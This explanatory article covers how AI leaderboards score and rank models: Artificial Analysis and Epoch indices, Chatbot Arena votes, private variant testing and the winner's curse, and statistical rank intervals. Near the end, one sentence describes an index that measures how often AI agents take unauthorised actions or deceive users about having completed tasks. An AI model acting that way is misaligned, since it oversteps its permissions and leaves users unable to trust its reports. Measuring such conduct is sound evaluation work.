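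In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests of the best models. The index's history fits that view, as Artificial Analysis changed its tests or weights four times between June and October 2026. The June version gave 34% to agent tasks and 18% to general knowledge, whereas version 5 weights its four areas equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but a buyer shouldn't compare a June score with a November one.

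### Accuracy and non-hallucination in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions on 42 topics and lets a model decline to answer. It enters the index as two separate scores. Accuracy, which counts declined questions as not correct, has a weight of 10%. The non-hallucination rate has a weight of 5% and equals 1 minus the hallucination rate,

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions} - \text{correct answers}} .$$

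The non-hallucination rate measures how a model responds when it doesn't give the right answer. A model that answers many questions correctly but guesses at the rest can rank first on accuracy and last on non-hallucination. The reverse can happen with a model that answers few questions correctly but usually declines to answer the others.

The website Tabbit gives figures for two Anthropic models on an earlier version of the test. The last three rows below are calculated from the first two rows using the version 5 weights.

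| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| Hallucination rate | 72.6% | 63.6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Accuracy minus wrong answers | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Contribution to the index | 8.09 | 8.36 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one than Fable 5 was. The two models tie on the test's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Fable 5 gains slightly more index points from the test because the index counts the hallucination rate separately. A buyer whose staff check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, while one who sends answers straight to customers might prefer Fable 5.

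Because accuracy and hallucination rate are weighted separately, a model that is accurate but guesses a lot can improve and still lose points. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. The gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. But the same number of wrong answers would be divided by fewer remaining questions, so its hallucination rate would rise to 74.9% and subtract 0.11 points. The index would fall very slightly, even though the model gave more correct answers and no more wrong ones. The net score doesn't have this problem.

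Apart from this 5%, the index does not measure whether a model can detect its own errors. Models must give a confidence with every HLE-Diamond answer, but only correctness counts. Artificial Analysis does use confidence in its Decision Index, which tests models on choosing from a fixed list of options. Each answer scores $50 \times (1 + c - (p - c)^2)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for its chosen option and $c$ is 1 if that option is right and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score. A wrong answer at 0.9 confidence scores 9.5 points out of 100, and a wrong one at 0.6 scores 32. Another 15% of that index depends on whether decisions stay the same when the tester rewords or reorders the options. Buyers who need a model to sort documents or route requests may learn more from the Decision Index than from the Intelligence Index.

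### Indices that estimate a hidden ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is, so nobody has to set the weights. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks and compares their difficulty using AI models tested on more than one of them. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

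Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}} ,$$

where $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

For example, suppose model P scores 73% on an easy test and model R scores 73% on a hard one. They have no test in common, but model Q took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a score of 73% means that a model's capability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty, 88% means 2 units above, and 50% means the two are equal. Q's results therefore show that the hard test is 2 units more difficult than the easy one, so R is 2 units more capable than P.

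Epoch fits all the capabilities and difficulties together. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In Epoch AI's published data, GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 142 and scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

This method suits comparisons over time, because new models don't have to take old tests. Epoch AI used it to show that GPT-4 led for roughly a year from March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. Fixed-weight indices handle such comparisons badly. By November 2, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery with an Artificial Analysis page had a version 5 score. Globaia, which charts AI progress since 2023, switched to the ECI because version 5 covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis launched its own alternative, the Progress Index, together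 with version 5. Artificial Analysis' *Indexes* describes it as an estimate from item response theory that can compare models released years apart.

Even with estimated difficulty, the index depends on someone's choice of benchmarks. If most of them tested coding, the hidden ability would mostly be coding ability. Old scores can also move by a few points when Epoch refits the index with new data. The more serious limitation for a buyer is that the index assumes a single ability. Under the formula, a more capable model should score higher on every benchmark, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every model ranked above it on the index at Terminal-Bench 4.0. The formula treats that result as an error, although it may be the most useful fact for a particular buyer.

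Fixed weights are useful for choosing among current models because anyone can see what each test contributed and replace the weights. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, which may be a better starting point for buyers in those fields than either general score.

### Comparing services with single models

The index tests most commercial models through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests. More than one model may answer these requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that flagged some prompts, and testers could have the service send those prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of index tasks. It distinguishes "pure" evaluations, which try to measure Fable 5 alone, from "practical" ones, which include refusals and the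 second model's answers.

Critics can object that a ranking of models shouldn't include a score that two models earned together. If Fable 5 would have scored 30 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the flagged tasks, its own index score would be about 2.4 points above the published one, which is a modest difference but larger than some gaps between the top models.

The reply is that customers buy the service, including its safeguards, so the practical score describes what they will get. This is convincing for a buyer whose requests trigger the safeguards about as often as the index tasks do. A biology company might trigger them far more often and so get the older model's answers much of the time. The reply is also less convincing for researchers who want to know which training methods work.

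Artificial Analysis departs from the practical standard on GDP.pdf. It extracts the documents' text itself instead of using the document features in companies' APIs, so that it compares the models and not the software around them. A law firm that uploads contracts through those features may therefore get better or worse results than the GDP.pdf score suggests.

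## Chatbot Arena: ranking by votes, and entering many versions to keep the best

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by which answers people prefer. Visitors write the questions and judge the answers themselves, so the site needs no fixed tests or weights. The research group LMSYS opened it in 2023. It later took the name LMArena, and Jung and colleagues analysed its votes under that name. Developers soon began quoting their Arena scores when they launched models, so they had a reason to look for ways to raise them.

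### From blind votes to scores

A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models that the site picks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and discards conversations in which a model gives away its identity, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who describe the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), chose comparisons over scores because so many different people would not grade to the same standard.

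A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength and predicts every result from the difference between two strengths. On Arena's scale, a model with score $R_i$ beats one with score $R_j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}} .$$

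A lead of 100 points gives $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or 64%. A lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, so voters would barely notice it.

The site finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The best-fitting scores put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C and should win 76% of the votes between them, even if the site has never paired them. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the site fixes one model's score and measures the others from it. A tie counts as half a win for each model. The site gives less weight to votes from pairs it shows often, so that these pairs don't dominate the result.

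The prediction for A and C assumes that each model is equally strong against every opponent and on every kind of question. Real votes don't fit this assumption perfectly. If C is unusually good at coding and A is weak at it, A may win much less than 76% of its matchups with C.

### How precise the scores are

A single vote between equally strong models has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. With this variance, the formula gives a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points for a model with $n$ votes, treating its opponents' scores as known. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, and a 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the score. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 9 points, so a lead must be about 18 points (a 52.5% win rate) to be statistically significant.

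Chiang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't match the real win rates. They set each model's rank at one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. In November 2025, Arena began giving every model its own position and showing the range of positions that the intervals allow.

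### Adjusting for length and formatting

Confidence intervals cover only random error, not the effect of voters' consistent tastes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) addressed users' complaints that the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high and that Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. The ranking changed when the team controlled for answer length and the use of headers, bold text and lists.

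The adjustment adds a term to the formula. If $g$ is the number of points that the difference in style is worth in a particular comparison, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j + g)/400}} ,$$

and the site estimates the value of each style feature from the votes, together with the scores. For example, suppose a model leads another by 100 points, but its answers are usually longer and contain more lists, and the votes indicate that this is worth 40 points. Its adjusted lead is 60 points, so it should win about 59% of votes when the answers look alike.

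In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that such adjustments rest on observational data and that cheerful answers may also tend to be better. Similarly, if a model writes longer answers because it explains more, adjusting for length removes some of its real advantage. A buyer can use the unadjusted ranking to see which model people prefer as it is, and the adjusted ranking to judge which they would probably prefer if the styles matched.

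### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weights model, in early April 2025. In its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison preserved, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download.

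They noticed the difference when the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons so that people could see what voters had seen. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to voters.

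LMArena then tested the released model, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, which came 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that it ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fall of 30 places is too large to blame on noisy votes. The two versions behaved differently, and voters much preferred the unreleased one.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models the group tracked when it came out, using the benchmark-based index described in the previous section, so the model was not especially weak. The lists contain different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable, but both are well below second place. Anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard should check that they can use the exact version listed.

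### Private testing before a launch

The experimental Maverick was public, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers were also testing many versions on the site under code names, seeing the scores privately, and choosing which to release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

To find the hidden models, the team ran 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The team found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate, because models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them and four of Meta's 27 attributions rest on only one or two answers. But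 many of the others rest on dozens of consistent answers, and the site's operators don't dispute that they allow private testing.

Singh and colleagues then tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the site that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

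The intervals extended roughly 20 points either side of the identical copies' scores. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance between two copies of the same model. Arena made the same objection, and it is right that the experiment shows no flaw in the scoring. But a developer who kept the copy that scored 1069 would still have gained four places by luck. The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

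### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best observed score among many to overstate the true performance behind it. Suppose $N$ candidates all have the same true score $\mu$, and each observed score has an independent error with standard error $s$. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one observed score is at most $x$. The best score is at most $x$ only if all $N$ scores are, which has probability $F(x)^N$. The average of the best score therefore exceeds the truth by

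$$E[\text{best}] - \mu = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - F(x)^N\bigr)\,dx .$$

A probability between 0 and 1 shrinks when multiplied by itself, so this is always positive when there is more than one candidate and any noise. For normally distributed errors, it equals $s$ times a constant that depends only on $N$ and is 1.54 for ten candidates.

| Equally good variants | Overstatement in standard errors | With 3,000 votes each | With 1,000 votes each |
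|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which gives 18 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This is an upper approximation, and the exact figure is 14. Arena's simulation gave about 11. Even an 18-point lead means being preferred only 52.6% of the time, but any of these differences could move a model up several places where scores are close.

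The calculation assumes that the variants are equally good, and real ones differ. Let their true scores have a standard deviation $t$ and write $c_N$ for the constant in the table. The best observed score is then above the variants' average by $c_N\sqrt{t^2 + s^2}$. This splits into a real gain and an overstatement:

$$\underbrace{c_N\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}}_{\text{real gain}} + \underbrace{c_N\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}}_{\text{overstatement}} .$$

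Singh and colleagues use a spread of 20 points as an example. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the chosen variant would score about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and only 4 would be luck. The more the variants differ, the less the winner's curse matters and the more the developer gains from learning which one voters like.

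The table also overstates the effect when the errors are correlated. If each pair of errors has a correlation $\rho$, part of the luck is common to all the candidates and can't help one to beat another. Only the remainder matters, and the overstatement becomes

$$c_N\, s\sqrt{1-\rho} .$$

With ten candidates, it falls from $1.54s$ to $1.09s$ at a correlation of 0.5, and to $0.49s$ at 0.9. High correlations are likely when a team compares ten versions of one model on the same fixed test, because the versions will mostly get the same questions right. On Arena, different visitors with different prompts judge each variant, so the errors are closer to independent and the table is a better guide.

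### The dispute over how much it matters

An early version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that private testing could add about 100 points to a model's score. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, objected that this simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width instead of modelling votes, and that it mixed up luck with real differences between variants. The note also argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues revised the simulation, which now estimates a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants with real differences between them.

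The formula above supports Arena's position on how much luck inflates the score. Collecting new votes on the released model reduces this overstatement further. Averaging 3,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones halves it, and using only the new votes removes it.

But fresh votes don't remove the real gain from choosing the best variant, which is the stronger part of the complaint. A developer that learns from thousands of free votes which of its 27 variants people like best will usually rank higher than one that has to guess from an equally good set, even though its models are no better on average. Arena replies that every developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. If all developers know about private testing and can afford it, the unfairness mostly disappears,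 but a smaller laboratory with only one version to enter would still be at a disadvantage.

The experimental Maverick really was better at winning votes, but a gain in voters' preferences may not be what a buyer needs.

### Unequal shares of votes and data

Every comparison gives the developers involved a real user's prompt, and developers who run their own models can collect every prompt those models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. Entering more variants brings in more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

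The site also shows some models more often than others. On their busiest days, a Google model and an OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled comparisons, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference, because they come from samples of 100 to 152 comparisons and the OpenAI peak came a day after the date in that model's name. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected to an early figure of 8.8% for open models, and put their share at 40.9%. The published paper's figures for open-weights and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

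To measure how much Arena data helps, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

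The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell slightly. One reason may be that many prompts recur, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena points out that a language model judged ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure how human votes would change. That is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but some improvement in human votes is still plausible because training on the kind of question a test uses usually helps.

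Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though the site officially listed 47 as retired. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, a smaller difference than the paper's language suggests. Retirement can still distort scores if the questions change over time. In one simulation, four models competed while the mix of tasks shifted, and one retired halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed, because the retired model's old results no longer reflected how it would do on the new tasks.

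### Rules since 2025

In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models and to label a released model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would remain until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives any model that was tested anonymously before its release a preliminary score until it has "enough" fresh votes, but does not specify how many.

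The policy also addresses the problem that the Maverick episode exposed. If a model is available early on Arena and its developer wants a score at launch, the developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the public release. The site removes the model if the two turn out to differ. It also publishes a list of retired models and requires at least 20% of comparisons to be between public models only.

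Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every variant's score and to set a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time. The policy includes neither change. Developers may still test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and receive the results privately. The version dated April 30, 2026 has the same rule. The preliminary label deals with most of the winner's curse, but readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

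### When two votes change the leader

Removing a few votes can change which model ranks first, even on a leaderboard with tens of thousands of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirms the reversals they report, but the method can miss smaller sets.

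| Data | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of these votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets have the most influence because a vote moves a score in proportion to how surprising the result is. The surprise is 0.5 when a model loses to an equal and 0.9 when it loses to a model it should beat 90% of the time. For a model with 3,000 votes, mostly against equals, removing one upset of the second kind raises its score by about 0.2 points.

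Two votes can therefore reverse only a lead far smaller than the standard error of 6.3 points. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, as their intervals should already have suggested. The researchers searched for the worst possible pair of votes, so the result doesn't show that two random votes are likely to change the leader. But intervals don't always reveal a fragile lead. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards on which one model was the only leader even after allowing for its interval, but lost that status when they removed a small share of votes.

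They suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The questions may matter more than the experts, since changing the ranking still required removing 1.67% of votes when a language model was the judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its stability may come from wider gaps between them.

Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

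### What votes leave out

Voters can only reward what they notice. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Jung and colleagues found the same weakness in Arena's mathematics votes. The style adjustment can't correct this, because a false statement can be as long and as well formatted as a true one.

The questions also come from the site's visitors, many of them software developers. Singh and colleagues note that prompts were limited to 12,000 characters, which excludes long contracts and reports. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A publisher or law firm that tested the models on its own staff's questions could get a different ranking.

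Because Bradley–Terry scores are relative, they also can't show whether any model is good enough. If every model improved by the same amount, no score would change. The formula can only count a "both are bad" vote as a tie or ignore it, although that vote may be the most important one for a buyer deciding whether to use a model at all. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that voters' standards have risen over time, which a relative score would hide.

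Votes don't show a model's price, whether its stated confidence is reliable, or whether it serves some groups of users worse than others. Arena has started to add other measurements. Its *Product Changelog* lists AutoEvals, launched in July 2026, which ranks models using programs trained on past votes and so probably misses the same things voters do. The Arena Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, departs further from voter preferences by measuring how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or deceive users about having completed a task.

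## Confidence intervals for ranks, applied to MMLU and TabArena

A model's rank depends on every other model's score as well as its own, so noise can move a model several places even when its own score barely changes. A rank interval gives the range of positions a model could hold, given the noise in the scores. Arena publishes such ranges, but most dashboards show a single position. The methods for calculating rank intervals grew out of the older problem of comparing machine learning algorithms over many datasets.

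### Demšar's tests for comparing classifiers

In the early 2000s, researchers had no agreed way to decide whether one classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) was better than another across datasets. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) reviewed five years of papers from a leading conference and found many that tested every pair of algorithms. Comparing seven algorithms this way takes 21 tests, and some are likely to look significant by chance.

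Demšar treated each dataset as one observation. More test items make an algorithm's score on a dataset more precise, but only testing on more datasets can show whether its advantage carries over to new ones. For two algorithms, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which orders the datasets by the size of the gap between the two scores and checks whether the larger gaps mostly favour one algorithm. For three or more, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks the algorithms on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

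The Friedman test shows only that some of the algorithms differ. To find out which, Demšar suggested the Nemenyi test, which calls two algorithms significantly different if their average ranks are at least a critical difference apart. With $k$ algorithms and $N$ datasets, this is

$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} ,$$

where $q$ comes from a published table and grows with $k$, because more algorithms mean more pairs to compare.

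Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. Their average ranks were 1.964, 2.000, 2.893 and 3.143, where rank 1 is best. The Friedman test showed a significant difference among the four. But under the Nemenyi test, two versions differ significantly only if their average ranks are at least 1.25 apart (the critical difference). The widest gap was 1.18, so the test showed no significant difference between any pair.

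If the researcher had planned only to test whether tuning improves on the original version, the same data would need three comparisons instead of six. The critical difference would fall to 1.16, and the version with both settings tuned would be significantly better than the original.

### When other models change the verdict

Ordering algorithms by average rank is equivalent to Borda count, so the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks, has the same weakness. Its result for two algorithms can depend on which others are in the comparison, as *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) showed.

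In one of their examples, algorithm A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on another ten, and B does the reverse. When only these two are compared, they are exactly equal. The researchers then add C, D and E, which all score between A and B on the datasets where B wins, but never on those where A wins. The average ranks become 4 for A and 2.5 for B. This gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical value of 1.4, so B now counts as significantly better, although neither algorithm's scores have changed.

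The problem also occurs with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes on 54 datasets, each time adding a different pair from five other classifiers. The difference between the two versions was significant in seven of the ten comparisons. The Wilcoxon test, which uses only the results of the two algorithms being compared, gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time. Benavoli and colleagues recommended using a test like this for each pair, then correcting for the number of pairs. Modern rank intervals are built the same way.

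### P-values and practical equivalence

A year later, Demšar joined two of these critics in arguing that the field should abandon significance tests. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) points out that a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the classifiers were equal. Researchers usually want to know the probability that one classifier is better, given the results.

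A p-value also depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. On a hepatitis dataset, two classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 test results and 0.048 with all 100, so more data alone made a trivial difference "significant". A high p-value doesn't show that two classifiers are equal, since there may be too little data to detect a difference.

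The alternative is to calculate how probable each conclusion is. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their mean accuracies are within 0.01 of each other. It reports the probability that the first is better by more than that, that the second is, and that the two are equivalent. Probabilities of 15%, 5% and 80% would give a buyer grounds to choose on price, which a p-value can't do. However, the analyst has to decide which differences are too small to matter, and no limit is uniquely correct.

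### Why score intervals don't settle a rank

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the many readers who judge a ranking by checking for overlap can miss a difference. Suppose two models score 0.80 and 0.83, each with a standard error of 0.01. Their 95% intervals, 0.78 to 0.82 and 0.81 to 0.85, overlap. But if the errors are independent, the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.014 and is significant.

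The number of rivals causes a separate problem, because a model's rank depends on how it compares with each of them, and any of those comparisons can be wrong. If a model has 14 equally good rivals and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) conclude in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* that intervals for individual scores generally don't yield valid intervals for ranks. A valid method has to start from the differences between models.

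### Building a rank interval

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each pair of models, run two paired tests on the same items, one for whether the first model is better and one for whether the second is.
2. Apply Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and makes the smallest pass the strictest threshold. With $K$ tests and an error rate of $\alpha$, the thresholds are $\alpha/K$, $\alpha/(K-1)$ and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that fails.
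3. Count the models that are significantly better and significantly worse. Among $n$ models,

$$\text{best possible rank} = 1 + \text{number significantly better}, \qquad \text{worst possible rank} = n - \text{number significantly worse}.$$

Suppose model M has four rivals, with these invented p-values:

| Rival | Test that the rival is better | Test that M is better |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.001 | 0.999 |
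| Q | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| R | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| S | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

A 95% interval allows a 5% error rate, which the method splits equally between the two columns. The thresholds in each column are therefore 0.025/4, 0.025/3, 0.025/2 and 0.025, or about 0.006, 0.008, 0.013 and 0.025. P passes and Q fails in the first column, while S and R pass and Q fails in the second. One of the five models is significantly better than M and two are significantly worse, so the 95% interval for M's rank is 2 to 3.

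Holm's correction can change a model's rank interval. If R's p-value had been 0.010, it would have been below the uncorrected threshold of 0.025 but above Holm's threshold of 0.008, so M's interval would have been 2 to 4.

The interval is valid because Holm's correction limits the chance of any false finding in each column to 2.5%, so with at least 95% probability, every significant result about M is correct. In that case, P is better than M, and R and S are worse, so M can't be first, fourth or fifth.

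This guarantee covers a single model that the reader chose in advance. A buyer who looks at a leaderboard and then picks the top model needs intervals that hold for all the models at once, because that model may rank first partly by luck. Such intervals require correcting all the tests together (20 tests for five models, 210 for 15), and they are wider.

### Fifteen models on MMLU

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, applied this method to 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects. They took 100 questions from each subject. Each model had answered every question under 100 prompt wordings, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

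Before running a paired test, an analyst has to decide what counts as one observation, or unit. This choice changes the standard error of the average difference between two models, but not the average difference itself.

| Unit | Number of units | What the interval covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | This set of questions and wordings | Each model has one possible rank |
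| Prompt wording | 100 | New wordings of the same questions | Models again clearly separated |
| Subject | 57 | New subjects like those in MMLU | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

Suppose one model leads another by 0.01 on average, and exactly one of the two is right on 25% of answers. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{570{,}000}$, or 0.0007, so the lead is about 15 standard errors. But if the lead varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of 0.05, treating subjects as the units gives a standard error of $0.05/\sqrt{57}$, or 0.0066, and the lead is only 1.5 standard errors. The first model is ahead on this test, but it might not be ahead on a different set of subjects.

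Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the wording analysis with 57 randomly chosen wordings to check whether the subject intervals were wider only because there were fewer subjects than wordings. The results hardly changed, so the order of these models depends much more on what the questions are about than on the prompt's wording.

For most buyers, single answers are the wrong unit of analysis. Answers to the same question under different wordings aren't independent, so the standard error is too small. The result also applies only to this set of answers, for which the average scores already give the order. Subjects are a better unit for a buyer who wants a general-purpose model, although MMLU's 57 subjects aren't a random sample. A buyer can therefore learn little from the intervals about work unlike an academic exam.

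A buyer interested in one subject should use that subject's questions as the units. In clinical knowledge, the models fell into several distinct groups. In virology, nearly all of them were statistically indistinguishable, so a hospital laboratory would have little reason to pay more for the model with the highest virology score. But with only 100 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

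Neuhof and Benjamini also tried removing the 27 of 57 subjects that barely separated the models. In each of these, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. Removing them makes the remaining differences easier to see, but the ranking then covers only the subjects on which the choice of model matters. A buyer who needs all 57 would get an exaggerated idea of how much the models differ.

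### The smallest difference that matters

With 570,000 answers, even a tiny lead is statistically significant. To avoid ranking one model above another because of such a lead, an analyst can test whether the model is better by more than a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that matters in practice.

Neuhof and Benjamini set the margin at two percentage points of accuracy. With that margin, models that had each held a single rank had overlapping intervals, even with single answers as the units. In the invented example, the lead of 0.01 no longer counts, however many answers there are. A lead of 0.025 counts with single answers as units, because it exceeds the margin by seven or eight standard errors. With subjects as units, it exceeds the margin by less than one standard error, so it doesn't count.

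The right margin depends on the use. A two-point difference might be irrelevant to a company whose staff check every answer, but very important to one that automates a million decisions a year. Buyers should set the margin before they see the scores, because otherwise they could pick one that puts a favourite model in first place. An analyst who estimates the margin from the data should use separate parts of the data for the margin and the ranking.

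### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

The subject-level interval describes a model's place on average over many subjects, but a buyer often wants to know where the model will rank on one new task. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, call the range for that rank a prediction interval. Adding tasks to a benchmark narrows an interval for the average, but it won't necessarily narrow a prediction interval. If a model ranks first on some tasks and tenth on others, its rank will still vary from task to task however many are added.

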